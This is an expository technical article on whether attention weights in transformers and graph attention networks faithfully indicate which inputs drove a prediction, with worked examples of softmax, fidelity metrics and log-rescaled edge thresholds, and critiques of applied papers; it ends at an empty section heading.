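# Attention weights as a measure of which inputs matter to a neural network's prediction

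## How attention weights are computed and what an explanation must do

An attention layer in a neural network combines several inputs into one output by taking their weighted average. The network computes new weights for each case, so the same word can get a large weight in one sentence and almost none in another. Attention spread from machine translation in the mid-2010s to most language processing, and it is the central operation of the transformer, the type of network behind current large language models. Networks that process graphs, such as molecules or citation networks, also use it.

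Each attention weight belongs to one input, so many researchers and practitioners have taken a large weight as a sign that the input drove the prediction. Others have disputed that reading since 2019. Judging the dispute requires knowing how a layer computes its weights and what an explanation of a prediction must do.

### Scores, weights and a prediction

Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative and receives the four words "a slow, lovely film". It first turns each word into features, a list of numbers. Real networks use hundreds of numbers per word. One is enough here, above zero for a favourable word and below zero for an unfavourable one. The attention layer then computes an attention score, written e, for each word. Scores can take any value. The softmax function turns them into attention weights, written α, by applying the exponential function to each score and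 dividing by the total:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

| Word | Score e | exp(e) | Weight α | Feature | Weight × feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 0.37 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| slow | 0 | 1.00 | 0.087 | −2 | −0.174 |
| lovely | 2 | 7.39 | 0.644 | 2 | 1.288 |
| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.237 | 1 | 0.237 |

The last column adds up to 1.35. The network converts this weighted sum to a probability with a final function, here 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The result is a 0.79 probability that the review is positive.

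Exponentials are always positive, so no word gets a weight of exactly zero. The weights sum to one, so raising one word's weight lowers the total weight of the others by the same amount. The ratio between two weights depends only on the gap between their scores. For example, "film" scores one point more than "slow", so it gets 2.72 times the weight. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the scores, along with all the network's other parameters, only to improve the prediction. Nobody specifies which words should get weight.

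### Two formulas for the score

A score always concerns a pair: an input j and a target i, the thing for which the layer computes the average. In the review the target is the text as a whole. In translation it is the next word of the translation, and this is where Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced what researchers now call additive attention:

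eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W qᵢ + U hⱼ)

Here hⱼ holds the features of input j, and qᵢ, the query, is a vector describing the target. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector v, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The inputs in this system are hidden states rather than bare words. A recurrent network first processes the sentence word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each position. This hidden state is a vector with information about the whole sentence and an emphasis on the words nearby.

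Three years later Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer on a cheaper formula, scaled dot-product attention:

eᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The network multiplies the target's features by one matrix to get the query q and the input's features by another to get the key k. It computes a score by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the results to get their dot product, and dividing by the square root of their length d. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so without the division, long vectors would produce scores so large that softmax would hardly respond to small changes, which would stall training. A third matrix turns each input's features into a value, and the layer averages these values.

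### Graph attention and the order of neighbours

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join them. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 documents and the edges are 5,429 citations. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, proposed a network, the GAT, in which every node updates its features by averaging those of its neighbours with attention weights. The score for the edge from node j to node i is

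eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(aᵀ[W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ])

where ‖ joins two vectors end to end, W and a come from training, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Softmax then runs over the neighbours of i only. Those neighbours include i itself, through an edge from the node to itself called a self-loop. The self-loop draws on the same total as the rest, so a node that gives itself a weight of 0.9 has 0.1 left for everyone else.

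This formula has a flaw that went unnoticed for some years. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, split the vector a into two halves, one for the target and one for the neighbour, and rewrote the score as

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(tᵢ + sⱼ), with tᵢ = a₁ᵀW hᵢ and sⱼ = a₂ᵀW hⱼ

The target contributes the same tᵢ to each of its edges. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest s gets the largest weight whatever the target is. For example, if three neighbours have s equal to 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for a target with t = 0, and 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 for a target with t = −3. The second distribution is flatter, but the order is the same. Brody and colleagues call this static attention, and they call attention dynamic if some setting of the parameters can give any chosen neighbour the largest weight for any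 given target.

Their repair, GATv2, moves the vector a outside the nonlinear step:

eᵢⱼ = aᵀ LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ ‖ hⱼ])

A small example shows the difference. Each node has a single feature, W computes the two differences hᵢ − hⱼ and hⱼ − hᵢ, and both entries of a are −1. The score is then −0.8 times the distance between the two features, so neighbours with features 1, 2 and 3 rank in that order for a target with feature 1 and in reverse order for a target with feature 3.

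To test whether this matters in training, Brody and colleagues built a dictionary lookup task. One row of nodes carries letters with numbers attached, a second row carries only letters, and the network has to find the number for each letter. A GAT with one set of weights could not fit even the training examples, whatever the size of the dictionary. With eight sets it fitted them but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both the training examples and new graphs, using one set of weights and dictionaries of up to 100 entries. The task is contrived, but the theorem behind it is general, and in 2021 all the popular software libraries used the older formula by default. In an original GAT, a neighbour may therefore get the highest weight for a particular target simply because it gets the highest weight for every target it is connected to.

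### Heads, layers, and text as a graph

An attention layer usually contains several heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own parameters and attention weights. The original transformer concatenates the outputs of eight heads and multiplies the result by another matrix. A GAT also concatenates the outputs of its heads, except in its last layer, where it averages them. Each GAT head has static attention, so a GAT with eight heads has eight fixed rankings.

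Networks also stack layers, so a node's features contain information from its neighbours after one layer and from its neighbours' neighbours after two. The part of the original transformer that processes the source sentence has six layers of eight heads, so it computes 48 weights for every ordered pair of words. Each layer also adds a word's previous features directly to the output of the attention step, and no attention weight applies to these added features.

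Transformers divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) treats each token as a node and connects every pair with an edge. A transformer layer then performs the same kind of update as a graph attention layer on this fully connected graph. Some transformers block certain connections, such as those from later words to earlier ones during text generation, by setting their scores to minus infinity before softmax. *Is an Image Also Worth 16x16=256 Superpixels?* (2026) points out that this mask serves the same purpose as a list of edges. Henderson, Mohammadshahi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Graph-to-Graph Models*, call attention weights "functionally equivalent to graph edges".

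Asking which words mattered is much the same as asking which edges mattered, so evidence from text is relevant to graphs, but not all of it transfers. Joshi writes graph attention with dot-product scores instead of the original GAT formula, and a dot product can reverse its ranking when the query changes. The static ordering, which stays the same for every query, is specific to the GAT.

### Why the weights looked like explanations

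The network has to compute the weights to make its prediction, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. They also enter the calculation directly, as the factors that multiply each input, and they look like percentage shares. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them as a grid of source words against translated words and found patterns that a linguist would expect. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", and then moved back one word at a time. For the French article "l'", the system put weight on both "the" and "man", because the form of the article depends on the noun. They concluded that the grid shows which source positions were more important to the system.

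Others also linked attention weights to importance, but more cautiously. Vaswani and colleagues named interpretability as a possible "side benefit" of attention, and Veličković and colleagues wrote that analysing the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability". By 2016, Li and colleagues were calling attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", which Jain and Wallace (2019) quote as typical of the field in *Attention is not Explanation*. Researchers mostly gave no argument for inferring importance from weight. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) observe that researchers rarely stated the assumption, even as pictures of attention became ubiquitous.

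*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a question-answering model that processes "John travelled to the garden" and gives "garden" the greatest weight. The paper rightly calls "importance" at this stage "abstract and ill-defined". The weight is a number inside the model, and although it is natural to conclude from it that "garden" was crucial to the answer, nobody has yet said what would have to happen to the answer for that conclusion to be false.

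### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. It is plausible if it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

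Asking people whether an explanation seems good measures only its plausibility. Checking whether they make better decisions with it does not measure its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than look for a single counterexample to disprove it.

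Measuring the degree of faithfulness is harder. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the papers in the debate and found that researchers from different areas often did not cite one another and mostly tested one or two tasks of their own choosing. The answers differed by task. Many papers judged attention against another importance measure as if that measure were correct, although other work had shown that such measures can mislead. Bibal and colleagues left open how to evaluate faithfulness, so the measures below are best treated as partial tests.

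### The yardsticks

Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Jain and Wallace compute it with the attention weights held fixed, so that it leaves out any effect an input has by shifting the weights themselves. Leave-one-out removes an input, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. For a model with two classes that is simply the change in probability. In the film review, with the remaining scores left as they were and softmax applied again, the figures are:

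| Word | Attention weight | Gradient importance | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.644 | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| film | 0.237 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| slow | 0.087 | 0.014 | 0.047 |
| a | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

In this example, gradient importance is the attention weight times a constant, because the features go directly into the weighted sum. In a real network, earlier layers mix information from different words first, so the two need not be proportional. Leave-one-out importance disagrees with the weights even in this small example. Removing "slow" changes the prediction almost three times as much as removing "film", although "slow" has only about a third of the weight.

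Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, puts a number on such disagreements. It goes through every pair of items and asks whether both measures put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Four words form six pairs. Attention and leave-one-out agree on the order of the words in five pairs and disagree on "film" and "slow", so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Every pair counts equally, including pairs of words that neither measure rates highly. Such pairs may be most of the 15,931 in a 179-word review, the average length in one dataset that Jain and Wallace used.

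Both importance measures belong to a family often called saliency methods, which are designed to identify the inputs an output depended on. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who wants to identify those inputs should prefer attention. Bibal and colleagues answer that the model learns its attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if they could also serve as explanations.

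Researchers on graphs more often test a whole selection of edges at once, with a pair of measures called fidelity. The definitions in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) are, with f for the probability of the predicted class and each quantity averaged over many graphs:

Fidelity+ = f(whole graph) − f(graph without the selected edges)

Fidelity− = f(whole graph) − f(selected edges alone)

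Sparsity = 1 − (number of selected edges / number of all edges)

A good selection has high Fidelity+, because removing it greatly lowers the predicted probability, and low Fidelity−, because keeping only the selection lowers the probability little or not at all. Papers on text call these ideas comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If the explanation of the film review is the single word "lovely", Fidelity+ is 0.79 − 0.54 = 0.25. Fidelity− is 0.79 − 0.88 = −0.09, which is negative because the model is more confident given the word alone than given the full text. Sparsity is 0.75. A cruder version of fidelity counts only changes in the predicted class and would give a Fidelity+ of zero here, since 0.54 still counts as positive.

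Fidelity+ is easy to satisfy on its own because, as *Zorro* (2021) notes, selecting the entire input earns the top score. Raising the threshold above which an edge counts as influential makes the selection sparser and tends to lower Fidelity+, so comparisons are fair only at equal sparsity. They also need a random baseline. In the experiments of *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, at a sparsity of 0.7, randomly picked edges scored a Fidelity+ of 0.09 on a dataset of sentences and 0.49 on the synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs. A score of 0.4 would therefore be well above chance on the sentences but below chance on BA-2Motifs.

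*GInX-Eval* (2023) describes a deeper problem. A graph with edges removed may look like nothing the model met in training, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) offers a softer test that deletes each edge with some probability. This keeps the graphs closer to the training data, but the lower that probability, the less the test can detect, and with no deletion every explanation scores zero. Plain fidelity is still used, for instance in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026). The same objection applies to leave-one-out on text.

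### The dispute of 2019

In February 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other importance measures, and different weights should produce different predictions. They reported that neither held consistently. That August, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that the verdict depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Jain and Wallace had wanted a faithful one, meaning one that identifies the inputs responsible for the output. The two papers also approached faithfulness differently. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs should get similar explanations, and tested this one text at a time, while Wiegreffe and Pinter compared whole trained models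 that make the same predictions. In 2023, *Explainability for Large Language Models* still judged the debate unlikely to end soon.

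## From attention weights to a list of influential edges: logarithm, rescaling and threshold

People who explain a prediction with attention usually want a short list of the words, chemical bonds or citations that mattered most. A graph with a thousand edges has a thousand weights in every head, most of them small, so the list needs a cutoff. One way to choose the edges is to take the logarithm of each weight, rescale the results to between 0 and 1, and keep the edges whose values are above a threshold.

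### The procedure

The starting point is a trained classifier and one graph, or one text treated as a graph.

1. Run the classifier and store the attention weights from one of its layers.
2. Combine the heads, for example by averaging them, so that each edge has a single weight α.
3. Take the logarithm of every weight.
4. Apply min-max rescaling to the logarithms, so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
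5. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, and count the edges that reach it as influential.

Steps 3 and 4 give each edge the value

s = (log α − log α_min) / (log α_max − log α_min)

where α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest weights on the list. Step 1 already involves a choice of layer. Published studies have used the first layer, the last layer or an average of two, and *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a rule for combining the weights along each path through the layers.

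Softmax makes the weights very uneven. Each extra point of score multiplies the weight by 2.72, so on an ordinary scale one edge is often near the top and the rest are bunched near zero. Taking the logarithm spreads out these small weights. The base doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies all the logarithms by the same number, which the rescaling divides out.

Steps 3 to 5 also preserve the order of the edges, since an edge with a larger weight always has a larger s. So once each edge has a single weight, the logarithm and the rescaling affect only how many of the top-ranked edges are listed.

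### The logarithm undoes softmax

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives, for an edge from input j to target i,

log αᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ − cᵢ, with cᵢ = log Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The constant cᵢ is the same for every edge into target i. Rescaling subtracts the smallest value from all the others, and this removes the constant. For one target and one head, the result is therefore

s = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

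Rescaling the raw scores without computing softmax gives the same numbers as rescaling the logarithms of the weights. In the film review from the previous section, the scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2 for "a", "slow", "film" and "lovely" become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. With a threshold of t = 0.5, the list contains "film" and "lovely". If we rescale the weights without taking logarithms, "film" gets 0.33 and the list contains only "lovely".

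Taking the logarithm of the weights and rescaling them also discards information about how concentrated the attention was. *Deciphering driver regulators of cell fate decisions from single-cell transcriptomics data* (2023) introduced CEFCON, a method for finding regulatory genes. CEFCON divides every score by 0.25 before softmax, so that attention focuses on fewer neighbours. In the film review, the same division raises the weight of "lovely" from 0.644 to 0.982 and cuts the weight of "film" from 0.237 to 0.018. The log-rescaled values do not change, because the division multiplies all the gaps between scores by the same factor. "Film" stays on the list with less than 2% of the attention, so being on the list does not mean that a word received much of the attention.

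### The equivalent cut-off on the original weights

An edge passes when s ≥ t. Multiplying out the definition of s turns this condition into

log α ≥ (1 − t) · log α_min + t · log α_max

and removing the logarithms gives

α ≥ α_min^(1−t) · α_max^t

The cut-off is a weighted geometric mean of the smallest and largest attention weights. At t = 0.5 it is the square root of their product. Without the logarithm, the cut-off is the corresponding arithmetic mean, (1 − t) · α_min + t · α_max. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so at any given t, rescaling with the logarithm keeps at least as many edges as rescaling without it.

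Suppose a target has four neighbours with weights 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and the threshold t is 0.5. Plain rescaling keeps one edge and log rescaling keeps two. Now suppose nearly all the weight of the fourth edge moves to the third, so the weights are 0.90, 0.08, 0.01995 and 0.00005. The table also includes the square root, a milder transformation than the logarithm.

| Transformation before rescaling | Cut-off, smallest weight 0.005 | Edges kept | Cut-off, smallest weight 0.00005 | Edges kept |
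|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4525 | 1 | 0.4500 | 1 |
| Square root | 0.260 | 1 | 0.228 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 0.067 | 2 | 0.0067 | 3 |

The log cut-off falls by a factor of ten, and a third edge joins the list because the weakest edge became weaker. The third edge also gained a little weight, but its earlier weight of 0.015 would have passed the new cut-off too. At t = 0.5, the smallest weight affects the cut-off as much as the largest does, even though it belongs to the edge that nobody expected to matter. A cut-off tied only to the largest weight avoids this. For example, keeping every edge with at least a twentieth of the largest weight gives two edges in both cases. This rule keeps every edge whose score is within 3 points of the highest.

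Rescaling also produces a list of influential edges even when no edge stands out, because it gives the strongest edge 1 and the weakest 0. With the nearly equal weights 0.252, 0.250, 0.2495 and 0.2485, both versions mark the first edge as influential and drop the other three. If all the weights are exactly equal, the formula divides by zero.

Whether to include self-loops has to be decided before these steps. If the 0.90 in the example is the weight a node gives to itself, plain rescaling returns only the self-loop. Without the self-loop, the remaining weights are 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and both versions keep the edge with weight 0.08.

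### Targets with different numbers of neighbours

The algebra so far covers one target, but a list for a whole graph pools the edges of many. The logarithms for each target are its scores minus its own constant, cᵢ. The number of neighbours, d, accounts for much of the difference between these constants. A target that attends equally to all its neighbours gives each a weight of 1/d, which is 0.5 with two neighbours and 0.02 with fifty. A pooled list would put the edges of the target with two neighbours far above those of the target with fifty, even though each target weights its neighbours equally.

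A simple correction multiplies each weight by d, counting the self-loop if there is one. Equal attention then gives 1 everywhere, and a value of 3 means three times an equal share. In logarithms the correction adds log d, and

log(d · αᵢⱼ) = eᵢⱼ − log(average of exp(eᵢₖ) over the inputs k of target i)

so the number of neighbours drops out of the constant, although the general level of the target's scores remains in it. Suppose that target A has two neighbours with equal weights, and target B has twenty, one with a weight of 0.24 and nineteen with 0.04:

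| Edge | Weight α | Pooled, log-rescaled | d · α | α divided by the target's largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, either neighbour | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B, strongest neighbour | 0.24 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 1 |
| B, each of the others | 0.04 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

The pooled weights rank both of A's edges above B's strongest. After the correction, B's strongest edge ranks first by a wide margin, and with t = 0.5 it is the only edge kept, with or without logarithms.

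CEFCON uses this correction "to make the attention coefficients comparable globally". Its human gene network has 25,332 genes and about 5.3 million edges, or roughly 209 edges per gene. If attention were split equally, each edge would get a weight of around 0.005 for a gene with the average number of edges and 0.25 for a gene with four neighbours. CEFCON computes attention separately for incoming and outgoing edges, multiplies each weight by the corresponding number of edges, and averages the two. It then averages over two layers, ranks the edges, and keeps at most eight times as many edges as genes.

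The correction can favour edges into well-connected nodes, because the largest possible value of d · α is d, the target's number of neighbours. An edge into a target with two neighbours can never score above 2, however large its attention weight, while an edge into a target with two hundred neighbours can reach 200. A corrected list can therefore consist mostly of edges into nodes with many neighbours.

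*The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025), where the nodes are the columns of a data table, rescales each target separately instead. The method averages the attention weights, sets each column's weight for itself to zero, and divides every remaining weight by the largest one for the same target. The last column of the table above shows the effect, ignoring self-loops. Every target now has at least one edge at 1, even targets like A whose attention is spread evenly. This is useful for finding each node's strongest neighbour, but it gives little information about which edges stand out in the graph as a whole.

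### Combining the heads

A layer with eight heads gives every edge eight weights. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, call it "far from trivial" to combine such weights with an irregular graph structure to select features. The result also depends on whether one averages across heads before or after taking the logarithm.

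Averaging across heads is the only step where the logarithm can change the order of the edges as well as the length of the list. For example, one edge might have a weight of 0.98 in one head and 0.02 in the other, while an edge elsewhere in the graph has a weight of 0.3 in both. Averaging the weights directly gives the first edge 0.5, which ranks it above the second. Averaging the logarithms gives it the logarithm of 0.14, the geometric mean, which ranks it below the second.

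Within one target, averaging after the logarithm is equivalent to averaging the heads' raw scores. A low weight in a single head can then move an edge far down the ranking, and heads with widely spread scores affect the ranking most. Averaging before the logarithm keeps the sum of the weights at one for each target and limits how much any head can contribute. This order seems safer for most purposes, though it cannot distinguish an edge with similar weights across heads from one whose weights differ sharply. *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment* (2026), a brain-imaging study, averages the weights themselves.

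A third option is to take the largest weight from any head, which is 0.98 in this example. This keeps edges that get a large weight from only one specialised head. But adding heads can raise the maximum but never lower it, so weights from an eight-head network are not comparable with weights from a two-head one.

### Zeros and the added constant

In theory, softmax never gives exactly zero, but computers round very small weights to zero. In the 16-bit half-precision format, this happens to weights below about 0.00000003. Masked connections also have a weight of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a single infinite value makes the rescaling impossible.

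The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every weight, or to replace every weight below the constant with the constant itself. The constant then takes the place of α_min in the cut-off. Suppose the four weights are 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 and 0, with t = 0.5. Raising the zero to 0.001 gives a cut-off of 0.03 and a list of two edges. Raising it to 0.00000001 gives a cut-off of about 0.0001 and a list of three. Programmers tend to choose such constants to prevent crashes, but here the choice also affects which edges are listed as influential.

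Masked connections are better left out, since the network could not have used them. To avoid zeros that come from rounding, a program can calculate log α as the score minus cᵢ, without computing the weight first. This removes the need for the constant, but an extremely small weight can still affect the list.

The nearest published relative of the whole sequence seems to be a method for making language models faster. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *DAM*, average a model's attention weights over a dataset, separately for each pair of positions, and raise any value below a small constant, such as 0.00000001, to that constant. They then apply the Box-Cox transformation,

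(x^λ − 1) / λ

which becomes the logarithm when λ = 0. They subtract the smallest value found in any layer or head, and keep the pairs above a threshold. The faster model computes attention only for those pairs, extended by pattern to longer texts.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure differs from the one above in two steps. They set λ to 0.5 instead of 0, and they do not divide by the range, so their threshold is not a fraction between 0 and 1. They had compared nine transformations on six attention maps from a Llama model. They judged that several, including the logarithm and min-max rescaling (each tried separately), squeezed the values too much or introduced artifacts. The Box-Cox transformation and the square root showed the diagonals and stripes in the maps more clearly. They preferred Box-Cox because its values were more compact, with a maximum of 2.00 on one map against 149.95 for the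 square root. However, with λ = 0.5 the Box-Cox formula is just 2(√x − 1), so the two transformations give the same picture on different scales. The square root of an average attention weight cannot exceed 1, so the figure of 149.95 probably comes from summed weights. Their comparison still gives some reason to worry that the logarithm can magnify differences among tiny weights, but they wanted visible patterns and a faster model and were not trying to identify the inputs behind a prediction.

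CEFCON also takes a logarithm, but at a later stage. It sums the corrected weights of a gene's edges and uses ln(1 + total) to measure the gene's influence. Because of the added 1, a gene with a total of zero gets a score of zero. Adding 1 also compresses small totals much less than adding a tiny constant would, because ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small.

### Rescaling for pictures and for thresholds

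Many applied papers rescale the weights without taking their logarithm. *AI-powered IC50 prediction for p53 inhibitors drug-target interaction* (2025), which predicts how strongly a molecule inhibits its target, is typical. It extracts the weights from the trained GAT, normalises them to the range from 0 to 1, and colours the molecule's bonds from dark blue to yellow. It sets no numerical threshold, so readers decide by eye which bonds count as bright, and the colour scale strongly influences that decision.

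Miao and colleagues also use min-max rescaling for display, but their network, GSAT, computes a separate probability for each edge and keeps the edge with that probability during training. A penalty limits how much information from the graph can reach the prediction, so in principle only edges that help predict the label end up with probabilities near 1. The probabilities do not have to sum to one over a target's neighbours, so an edge does not lose weight merely because its target has many neighbours.

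For their figures they rescale the probabilities within each graph. This again gives a graph with probabilities between 0.50 and 0.60 the same range of shades as a graph with probabilities between 0 and 1, and the reader cannot tell the two apart from the picture alone. *TopInG* (2025), a later method with the same aim, displays its edge weights without rescaling because, according to the paper, its training already separates the important edges clearly from the rest.

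*MultiGATE* (2025) comes closer to the full procedure because it rescales the weights and then applies a numerical threshold. The method analyses tissue samples to look for stretches of accessible DNA, called peaks, that regulate particular genes. It pools all attention weights between peaks and genes, leaves out the self-loops, and maps the rest linearly onto the range from 0 to 1. The distribution of the resulting values has two humps. The method fits a bell curve to each and places the threshold where the curves cross, at 0.204 for human hippocampus and 0.141 for mouse brain. *MultiGATE* interprets the lower hump as noise and the upper one as biologically meaningful.

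Deriving the threshold from the data is more principled than picking 0.5, but pooling the weights across targets makes the result harder to interpret. In *MultiGATE* the raw scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can change a weight by a factor of at most 2.72, as can closeness on the genome. Two edges into the same target can therefore differ by a factor of at most about 7.4. Any larger difference among the pooled values must be between edges into different targets, and the obvious explanation is that those targets have different numbers of neighbours, d. The humps may therefore partly separate targets with few neighbours from targets with many. Multiplying the weights by d before fitting the curves would be an easy way to check this.

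### Fixed numbers and shares of attention

The simplest selection rule sets the number of edges in advance. Nerrise, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *An Explainable Geometric-Weighted Graph Attention Network for Identifying Functional Networks*, used brain scans of 35 people with Parkinson's disease to predict how badly the disease affected their walking. Each graph had 165 brain regions, all connected to one another, so every target had the same number of neighbours and needed no degree correction. The network had two attention layers with two heads each. For each edge, Nerrise and colleagues took the maximum attention weight over the heads and averaged it over the participants in a class. They then kept the L largest values and set the others to zero.

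Neither the logarithm nor rescaling changes a top-L list if applied after the heads are combined, because both preserve order. The smallest weight and the added constant also no longer matter. The drawback is that L is the same whether three connections hold most of the attention or the network spreads it evenly over thousands. The averages in this study also come from very few people, with only four participants in each of three of the four severity classes.

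Another rule looks at shares of attention. Wang, Campino and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding positive selection in Mycobacterium tuberculosis with phylogeny-guided graph attention models*, trained a GAT to recognise mutations that natural selection favours, such as those that make tuberculosis bacteria resistant to drugs. The nodes of each graph are 1,000 bacterial samples, and edges join samples that are close on the family tree. They average the weights of the first layer's eight heads and compute what they call Top-k Attention Mass:

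TAM(k) = sum of the largest fraction k of the weights / sum of all the weights

For a well-known mutation that causes resistance to the drug rifampicin, the top 10% of edges held 65.6% of the attention.

Wang and colleagues use this number to describe how concentrated attention is, but it can also be used to select edges, by keeping the smallest group that holds, say, 95% of the total. In the example with weights of 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, that group has two edges. It still has two if the smallest weight falls to 0.00005, because the top two hold 98% either way. In this respect, a share of attention is a better basis for a list than a log-rescaled threshold.

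The share of attention held by the top 10% of edges also depends on how much the number of neighbours varies. For example, a graph might have 100 targets, half with two neighbours and half with eighteen, with every target attending equally to all its neighbours. Of the 1,000 edges, the top 10% are the 100 edges into the small neighbourhoods, each with a weight of 0.5. They hold 50% of all the attention only because their targets have fewer neighbours. The 65.6% in the tuberculosis graph should therefore be compared with the share under equal attention on the same graph, which may be well above 10%.

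Tied weights are another problem in that study. Each sample has only one feature, whether the mutation is present, and distances on the family tree run up to seven steps. A first-layer head can therefore give at most fourteen different weights to a node's neighbours, so a cut at exactly 10% may separate edges that the network treats identically. A high share shows that attention is concentrated, not that the edges influence the prediction, so the Alzheimer's study also removes the top 10% of edges as a check.

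### A threshold from the histogram

*TurkSentGraphExp* (Kilic and Tulu, 2025) derives the threshold from the distribution of the weights and also measures the fidelity of the resulting lists. It classifies Turkish reviews by sentiment and aims to explain each decision with pairs of words. In one example, "Ne yemekleri güzeldi, ne de hizmeti" ("Neither the food nor the service was good"), a list of single words might highlight "good" and suggest a positive review, whereas an edge between "neither" and "food" can capture the negation.

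They use attention twice. First, they run each review through BERTurk, a transformer trained on Turkish text, and connect each word to the k words with the highest attention weights for it, averaged over BERTurk's layers and heads. They hoped these edges would follow the grammar of the sentence, but no single head reached an accuracy above about 0.2 on sentences with known grammatical links. Second, they train a GAT or GATv2 on the graphs and use the attention weights of its last layer as the importance of each edge. The explanation can't include a pair of words that the first stage leaves unconnected, even if the pair matters to the meaning.

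To select edges, the algorithm sorts the last-layer weights into the bins of a histogram. It tries every boundary between bins as a threshold, dividing the edges into a low group and a high group, and computes the between-class variance:

P₀ · P₁ · (m₀ − m₁)²

P₀ and P₁ are the shares of edges in the two groups, and m₀ and m₁ are their average weights. The boundary with the highest value becomes the threshold, and the edges above it form the explanation. This is Otsu's method, a 1979 technique for separating objects from the background in images.

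The algorithm does not use a logarithm, and adding one would change the results. For the weights 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, the formula gives 0.141 with one edge in the high group, 0.058 with two and 0.020 with three. The first value is the largest, so the list has one edge. For the logarithms of the same weights, the values are 2.86, 2.95 and 1.71, so the list has two edges. If the last two weights are changed to 0.01995 and 0.00005, the values for the logarithms are 5.35, 7.82 and 11.18, and the list has three edges. A fixed threshold of 0.5 produced the same lists. With the histogram, the user does not have to choose t, but the smallest weight can still change which edges are on a log-transformed list.

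Kilic and Tulu combine the two fidelity measures into one number, the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−. They report a 10 to 40% improvement, depending on sparsity, over GNNExplainer, a method that searches for the edges that best preserve a trained network's prediction. They also show three mixed hotel reviews, such as one that calls the hotel comfortable but the service inadequate, in which their method puts high weights on the phrases that express sentiment. The reviews are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but only the fidelity scores help show whether they are faithful.

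The fidelity result is weak evidence for several reasons. The three test sets contain only 250, 20 and 5 texts. Kilic and Tulu compare their method with one competitor but not with randomly chosen edges, which can score surprisingly well on some datasets. Their sparsity measure also counts words instead of edges, so if five remaining edges touch all the words in a ten-word sentence, sparsity is zero even if most of the edges have been removed.

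On the hotel reviews, the GAT reached a macro-F1 score (an average of per-class accuracy measures) of 0.74, while the two networks without attention scored 0.11 and 0.21. Giving every review the same label would score about 0.17, so those two networks had evidently failed to learn the task. On the blog posts, all four networks scored between 0.30 and 0.32.

The comparison is also a weak test of the histogram threshold. The algorithm produces only one list of edges for each text, but a comparison across levels of sparsity requires lists of many lengths. Such a comparison mainly tests attention's ranking of the edges, and all the selection rules above start from that same ranking.

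## What the algebra says about weight and influence

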